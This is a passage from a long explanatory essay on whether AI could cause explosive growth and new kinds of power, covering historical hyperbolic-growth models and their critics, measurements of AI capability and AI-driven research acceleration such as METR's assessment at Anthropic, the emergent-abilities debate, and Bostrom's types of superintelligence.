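The forecast did well for three decades. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the growth rate had already started to fall. Under the formula, growth rises from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990 and more than 40 percent in 2024. The real rate was about 2 percent in the 1960s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s, and StatisticsTimes gives 0.83 percent for 2026. Even with doomsday moved to the late end of the margin of error, the formula's population for mid-2026 is far too high, at about 31 billion.

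The trend broke because people had fewer children as they became richer. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought society would need a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although nobody built such a mechanism worldwide.

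### More people, more ideas

Kremer explained why population growth sped up for so long and why it then stopped speeding up. His simplest model makes two assumptions. The first is that any number of people can use an invention once somebody has made it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when better technology produces more food, people have more surviving children until income per person falls back to where it started.

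In the model, output is AP^α, where A is technology, P is population, and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then AP^(α−1). If that stays constant, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. With α at two thirds, technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people. Technology itself grows at the rate gP, where g is each person's research productivity, so the growth rate of population is

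(dP/dt)/P = gP/(1−α)

Doubling the population therefore doubles its percentage growth rate. This relationship is the growth equation from the theory of runaway growth, with an exponent of 2.

Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. Across 37 periods, the population growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. But technological progress might have sped up for some other reason and made population grow faster. To separate the two explanations, Kremer needed populations that could not learn from one another.

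At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If these regions started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
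|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the technology of the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island in the same order as their land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering but had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which the Tasmanians lacked. The Tasmanians also lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that remained inhabited, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

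That is suggestive, but it is a sample of five, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as a greater variety of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the densities themselves less well than their ranking. For it to reach the Old World's density by 1500, population has to affect growth about six times as strongly as it does in Kremer's worldwide data. Even then, the model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. Kremer suggests several possible reasons, including differences in land quality and a starting population larger than estimated. The test supports the idea that more people produce more technology, but it is weak evidence that growth was hyperbolic.

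With a more realistic assumption about births, the same model explains why the trend broke. Population cannot grow arbitrarily fast, so accelerating technology eventually grows faster than population, and income per person rises. Higher income leads to more surviving children in poor societies but fewer in rich ones. Once income passes a certain level, population growth falls, and better technology no longer produces more inventors. Kremer published this in 1993, about when the actual population began to fall behind the doomsday curve.

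### A few separate modes of growth

World output is a more useful measure than population for the period after incomes began to rise. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson extended the economic historian Brad DeLong's reconstruction of output back to two million BC. He proposed that the economy grew exponentially for long periods and occasionally switched to much faster exponential growth.

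Hanson fitted two models based on this idea. The first is a sum of four exponentials. The second uses three and lets each new mode either replace the old one or work alongside it, so transitions can be sudden or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Doubling time, three exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | none |
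| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson preferred the second version. In it, farming takes over from hunting abruptly, which makes sense because both need the same land. Industry takes over slowly, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories then supplied farms with better tools.

He also asked how fast a further mode would grow and when it would start. In the second version, each mode was about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a doubling time of roughly one to two weeks. In his later version of the paper, Hanson describes a doubling time of days. The start date is much less clear. If the industrial mode lasted for as much growth as farming or hunting did, the second version puts its end in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The first version gives 1963, 2032 or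 2066, or 2162 if the growth of animal brains also counts as an earlier mode.

In the second version, the industrial mode overtakes the older economy in 2020. The model's growth rate at that point is the average of the two modes' rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years. But David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

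### One curve with chance built in

Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to the single accelerating curve and added random shocks. An epidemic or a change of climate might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and a model should allow for such alternative histories. In rough form, his equation is

growth rate of output = sY^B + δ + random shock

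where Y is world output, s sets the pace, and δ covers steady gains or losses from outside. The exponent B measures how much a larger economy speeds up its own growth. Using data back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling output therefore makes the first term about 46 percent larger.

Because B is positive, the equation can reach infinity. In Roodman's preferred fit, the median date for this is 2047 and the chance that it never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹, although he had hoped that the random shocks would make it merely possible. That probability assumes that the equation is right and will stay right. The chance that it is wrong is far larger. Von Foerster's formula, for example, has already failed because the birth rate changed.

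The model also shows signs of fitting poorly in the other direction. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, but only about one in five would fall in that range if its shocks were the right size. The recorded path is therefore smoother than the histories the model generates, possibly because scholars who reconstruct ancient populations join a few uncertain points with smooth lines.

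Roodman does not expect infinite output. He found that the infinities disappear once the model includes the economy's effect on natural resources, and that explosive growth can then lead to a collapse. He considers a wide range of future paths credible and takes the result mainly as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or growth might destroy something the economy needs.

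Income per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820, which looks like good evidence against an explosion. Roodman replies that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. When technology, capital and population all feed one another, growth speeds up or slows down, and standard models get a constant rate only by assuming one. Population growth is the most natural source of steady growth, yet in the United States it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. The steady period might therefore be temporary, and either slower or faster growth could follow it.

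### Weak data and flattering charts

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel questions whether the ancient data can support any of these curves, and whether one accelerating curve describes history better than a few separate steps.

A single guess about ancient population can determine whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. Kremer's table gives 50 million people in 1000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000. On these figures, growth slowed from 0.12 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.04 percent after it. If the true population in the year 1 was half as large, growth instead sped up from 0.05 to 0.11 percent. An error that large is quite possible, because few censuses survive from the period. Removing the doubtful figures does not clearly strengthen or weaken the case for continuous acceleration, because some of them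 support it and others count against it.

In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a commenter who appears to be Roodman concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to an informal debate, but defends the attempt. Any curve fits the data if whatever it misses can be called "error", so a model has to specify how the errors arise before the data can count against it.

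This problem affects the choice between a single curve and a series of steps. Hanson's best hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004, while his four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent. But four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three, so we would expect the exponentials to fit better even if history were a hyperbola with some noise. Kremer found no clear break at the start of the Industrial Revolution when he tested the full period, but when he ended the data in 1960 he could find one around 1800. He thought research might have become more productive around 1800.

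Both readings fit what happened before 1900, but they lead to different expectations about future growth. If a single process has been speeding up all along, the slower growth of recent decades needs explaining, and acceleration might resume once the cause of the slowdown is gone. If history consists of separate steps, growth can stay at its present rate for a long time, and a new step needs a new cause.

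Charts of milestones have a further weakness. François Meyer argued in 1947 that history was accelerating, citing four upswings, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, 1100 and 1750, with shrinking gaps between them. Kurzweil's historical charts include many more events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. They plot how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one, and the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

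The choice of events can create such a line. Suppose a historian picks one important event from about a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then a tenth as long as the one before, so history seems to accelerate towards the present. A historian using the same method in 1500 would have seen it accelerate towards 1500. Kurzweil responded to the charge of selection bias by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, which showed a similar pattern. But nearly all the lists were compiled in modern times by people who had the same reasons to include more recent events, so their agreement does not remove the bias. With population and output, other researchers can at least try to measure the quantities again.

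The economist William Nordhaus looked for more recent evidence in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, runaway growth is possible only if computing and information can easily replace ordinary inputs such as labour. An economy approaching that point should show signs in advance, so Nordhaus tested for them in economic statistics. He concluded that a singularity was not near. But his statistics predate current AI systems, and if a software explosion happened inside one company, it might not appear in national accounts until the company began selling the results.

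### From past accelerations to a forecast

Some accelerations are too large for bad data to explain. Kremer's figures put population growth below 0.00073 percent a year before 10,000 BC and at 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, at least fifty times as fast. Even if the later rise in population was only a quarter as large as the figures show, the growth rate would still have risen more than thirtyfold. The rate in the 1960s was nearly thirty times the rate between the years 1 and 1600. A forecaster who argued that the world economy could not grow much faster because it never had would have been wrong before each of these changes.

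The dates these models give vary widely. Hyperbolas fitted to much the same history have given 2004, 2026 and 2047, and Hanson's modes gave dates from 1963 to 2162. Output has also stopped following the accelerating pattern. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double each time, starting from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next one took 20 years.

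Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for both the long acceleration in growth and its recent steadiness. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output led to more people, capital and technology, and each of these raised output further. Then birth rates fell and more output stopped leading to more people. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. If machines could do the work of people, including research, more output could again lead to more inventors. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise notes that biological limits on growth might matter less if machine intelligence could replace human labour, but finds it unclear how much weight forecasts should give the long trend.

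Whether machines can complete the feedback loop depends on what AI systems can do, which past growth rates don't show. The record also has no precedent for the speeds proposed in the theory of software explosions. The fastest doubling of world output so far took about 15 years, while models of software progress use timescales of months. And because the figures are world totals, they don't show whether all countries gained together or a few pulled far ahead, as happened in the Industrial Revolution.

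## What measurements of AI research show so far

Researchers have begun to measure how fast AI systems are improving and how much these systems speed up AI research. Their results bear on three separate questions: whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially, whether the growth rate is rising, and whether AI is causing that rise. Without any help from AI, a company that doubles its computing power every year may see steady exponential growth, and the growth rate will rise if the company starts tripling its computing power instead. Only a rise caused by AI supports the second step in the argument about power, and the effect must also be strong enough to keep going.

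### How long a task AI can finish

Most tests of AI stop being useful within a few years because new models get nearly everything right. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, avoids this problem by rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks. One has 66 single steps of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another has problems on which most human experts can make progress given eight hours.

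METR works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time and calls this the model's 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, not that the model works for an hour.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
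| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days, or a little under fourfold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every 89 days, or about seventeenfold a year, but this figure is sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR (2026) had put it at 109 days, or about tenfold a year, before revising its set of tasks. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute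 are close to four months, or eightfold a year. All the estimates for the period since 2024 are faster than the earlier pace, but they differ on how much faster.

The required success rate matters even more than the choice of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR originally estimated the model could complete tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, the estimate was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would care more about the 80 percent estimate.

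METR says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but few of its tasks are long enough. Even for Opus 4.5, the margin of error extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. In June 2026, METR also said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The measured horizons therefore show fast exponential growth up to early 2026 but provide little information about the months since.

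### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, using a statistical model that jointly estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. Models that never took the same test can therefore be compared on one scale. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

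A rise from 150 to 167 is larger than it looks because index scores rise with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates from Epoch's data that doubling that computing power adds about 4.5 points and multiplying it by ten adds about 15. A gain of 15 points in a year therefore matches the improvement from ten times the training computing power with unchanged methods. A steady yearly gain in points is exponential growth, and growth is super-exponential only if the yearly gain keeps rising.

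Epoch found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Using data to September 2026, it estimates a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate seems to have increased once and then held steady.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability for acceleration. Epoch fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

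That explanation matters for the third question. The speed-up in 2024 probably came from people who found a better way to train models, because AI systems could do very little research on their own early that year. Anthropic released Claude Code, one of the first widely used coding agents, in February 2025, almost a year after the pace changed. *METR Time Horizons* stresses that people also contributed by buying more chips, with companies greatly increasing their purchases each year, and notes that they cannot keep this up for more than a few years. It suggests that the faster pace may be temporary, that it may lead to AI able to do most human work in the late 2020s, or that models may master the benchmarks without reaching that level.

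By the spring of 2026, some people suspected a second acceleration in AI progress, this time caused by AI itself. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview two months after that. Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be starting, but that it was too early to tell.

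### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on this second change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

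METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Almost all of that baseline period comes after the acceleration in 2024, so this would be a second acceleration.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

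Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that the gap may exist because the tests understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also thinks the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

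The measurements depend heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer models it could include. The blogger thezvi admits in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

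METR rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. Staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

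In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees with access to the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up each employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole gets done only about twice as fast. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and had cited past research showing that people judge such gains poorly.

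For the public, the largest problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them.

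An earlier episode shows why outside review is useful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

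### What the companies count

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. The figures are striking, but they measure different things, and all of them come from the companies themselves.

| Company | What it counts | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80 percent in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1 percent in February 2026, 26 percent in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
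| OpenAI | Share of research computing power used to run coding models internally | Grew 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Google | New code that AI generated | 50 percent | Alphabet, its parent company |

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the pace of research. Programmers have always handed routine work to tools, and a model that writes many lines may only be writing the easy ones. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR estimates that the company's pace of progress has only roughly doubled.

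OpenAI's 100-fold increase means that the share more than doubled every month. The increase shows that researchers find the models worth running, but it measures what goes into research, and a hundred times the input does not bring a hundred times the benefit. The starting share may also have been tiny.

Anthropic's figure for work that Claude leads comes closest to measuring whether AI is taking over research. It is also the hardest to check, because Claude models did the rating. A constant error would not change the trend, but a newer model might rate such work more generously than an older one did. Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers at decision points in real projects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the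 Claude models of 2025. Choosing the next experiment is closer to what people call research taste than writing code is.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made that measurement itself. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

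### Trials with a comparison

Self-reports need to be checked by comparing work done with and without AI, and METR ran the best-known comparison in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

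The slowdown finding is now out of date because those programmers used models with a time horizon of an hour or less. But the gap between what they believed and what happened is still relevant to every survey of AI's benefits, including the polls at Anthropic.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Those who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these results unreliable because AI had become too popular for the design to work. Some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the cases in which AI helps most, and it probably underestimates the time saved. The refusals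 are some evidence that AI is useful, although they don't show how useful.

Both trials concern programming with a person in charge. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that had to do the research themselves. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

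Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the judges knew how they had answered the same questions themselves. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that the models carry out research well but do not yet do much of it alone. It also fits McCandlish's summary that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

### How strong the loop has to be

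AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration and try to quantify it. In the loop they describe, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, which makes models more capable, which adds to research effort.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the whole loop, and acceleration sustains itself if

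return to research × response of capability to efficiency × response of research effort to capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, so each year developers need about a third as much computing power for the same result. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They assume that doubling an algorithm's efficiency helps as much as doubling computing power, which puts the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5 on their scale. For the product of the three links to reach 1, the last link must be at least 0.15, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. This means that one more point on the Epoch index has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

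Gaining a point through better algorithms requires algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. Because ideas get harder to find, research effort then has to grow by about 15 percent for progress to continue at the same rate. The threshold is reached if the improved model supplies that much extra effort, since progress can then continue without more staff or computing power. If the model supplies more, progress speeds up.

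To estimate the loop's actual strength, the paper starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. At that time, researchers had no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in the meantime Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which puts the loop's strength at a little under 0.6. Each improvement therefore supplies more than half the research effort the next one needs, and the rest has to come from people and money.

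A fourfold gain is very likely too high, according to the paper. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's own survey of technical workers, would give only about 4 percent per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when every part of the training process is counted. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. On the other hand, rapid growth in OpenAI's internal use of coding models suggests that research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again.

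Better algorithms also may not be a substitute for more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, find that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some advances help only those who also train on a larger scale. Progress would stall if the supply of chips stopped growing, even if AI researchers invented many such algorithms.

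The calibration also leaves out a slower loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better models. This loop is already operating inside AI companies, and it could speed up progress even if the software loop stayed below its threshold.

### A faster pace or a rising one

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the rate of progress has not kept climbing. The public record up to September largely supports this. The best score on the Epoch index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch finds since 2024. Naam also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

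A feedback loop below its threshold would produce this kind of record. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and then improves no further, progress speeds up once, then slows as the remaining ideas get harder to find, unless people add more researchers or chips.

The reply is that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average of 9 percent over the past two years probably understates the value of the latest points. In the Anthropic polls, reported gains doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model a few months later. If the newer model scores less than about five points higher, a true doubling would put the loop above the 15 percent threshold. The polls are too poor to make this calculation reliable, but it shows how quickly the answer could change.

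METR found a second acceleration at one company, Anthropic, with AI as the likely main cause. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this view, which changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic was adding computing power throughout, so its progress does not show what would happen if outside inputs stayed fixed. There is now fairly good evidence that the pace has increased, moderate evidence that AI contributes to the increase, and weak evidence that the process can sustain itself.

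Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be confined to a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research to sustain the acceleration. Models could therefore keep improving at writing and testing code while improving slowly at running a business or winning someone's trust, perhaps because there is little data to learn those skills from. METR measured a speed-up on well-specified tasks, where such a split would be hardest to notice.

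The split could also make the acceleration temporary, ending it once AI has made the easier improvements. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process a hundred times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by just under half, and further improvements save almost nothing. Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

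Progress in narrow skills could still lead to progress in broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system aimed only at raising benchmark scores that discovers a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, even after release. A lack of data would then limit the broader skills much less.

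## Whether greater capability brings new kinds of power

Even if AI progress keeps speeding up, it would not necessarily create new kinds of power, which is the third step in the argument. A model could become far better at mathematics without giving anybody a new way to get what they want. But a modest and predictable improvement can let a system finish a job that it could never finish before.

### How steady gains produce a sudden ability

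If a task needs 30 steps in a row and a single mistake ruins everything, a system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task in 0.9³⁰ of its attempts, or 4 percent. At 99 percent per step, it completes 74 percent. An improvement that looks slight in tests of single steps can therefore make a system useful for a whole task at which it was previously useless.

The table follows such a system while its error rate halves every year.

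| Year | Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1 in 4.5 million |
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 21% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 47% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 69% |

The error rate falls exponentially throughout, with no sudden change in any year. But a test of only the whole task would have shown a success rate near zero at first, then a rise from 4 to 47 percent in two years.

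Such thresholds are less sharp when people can try again. With a 4 percent chance each time, fifty independent attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Checking helps even more. If someone can spot each failed step and repeat it once, 90 percent reliability per step becomes 99 percent, for about a tenth more work. People can then match a better system by using more of the older means. This doesn't work when attempts take a lot of time or money, when nobody can tell which step failed, or when a failure alerts an opponent who can prevent further attempts.

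### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about whether language models show real jumps of this kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. On short arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did much better.

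Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused the jumps. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so the score behaves like the 30-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by scoring them more harshly.

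This explains many of the jumps, but they matter just as much for power. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. When a nearly correct result is useless, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and the score that gives partial credit is useful mainly as advance warning.

Later work suggests that the warning is imperfect. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting general text fell below a certain value, even under smoother scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that extra training on a task makes the ability appear first in smaller models. They used this to forecast the jump for models with up to four times the training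 compute. That gives about a year's notice at recent growth rates, but only if forecasters know which task to test.

### Faster, more numerous or better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describes three ways in which a mind could far exceed human ones.

Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. That brings new power only when there is a deadline, and even then the physical world limits what speed can do. A mind running 10,000 times as fast as a person's would experience a teacup's fall from a table as lasting more than an hour, and the week a cell culture needs to grow as 190 years. Speed therefore helps most where all the work happens inside computers, as in mathematics or programming.

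Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together perform far better than any existing group. It looks like the clearest case of a purely quantitative gain, since companies and scientific communities are weaker examples of the same thing. Such a gain can still bring a new kind of power if it makes something affordable for the first time. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people, roughly one for every 180 citizens, but could not listen to every telephone call, even with twice the staff. AI systems that understand speech could listen to every call for the cost of the computing.

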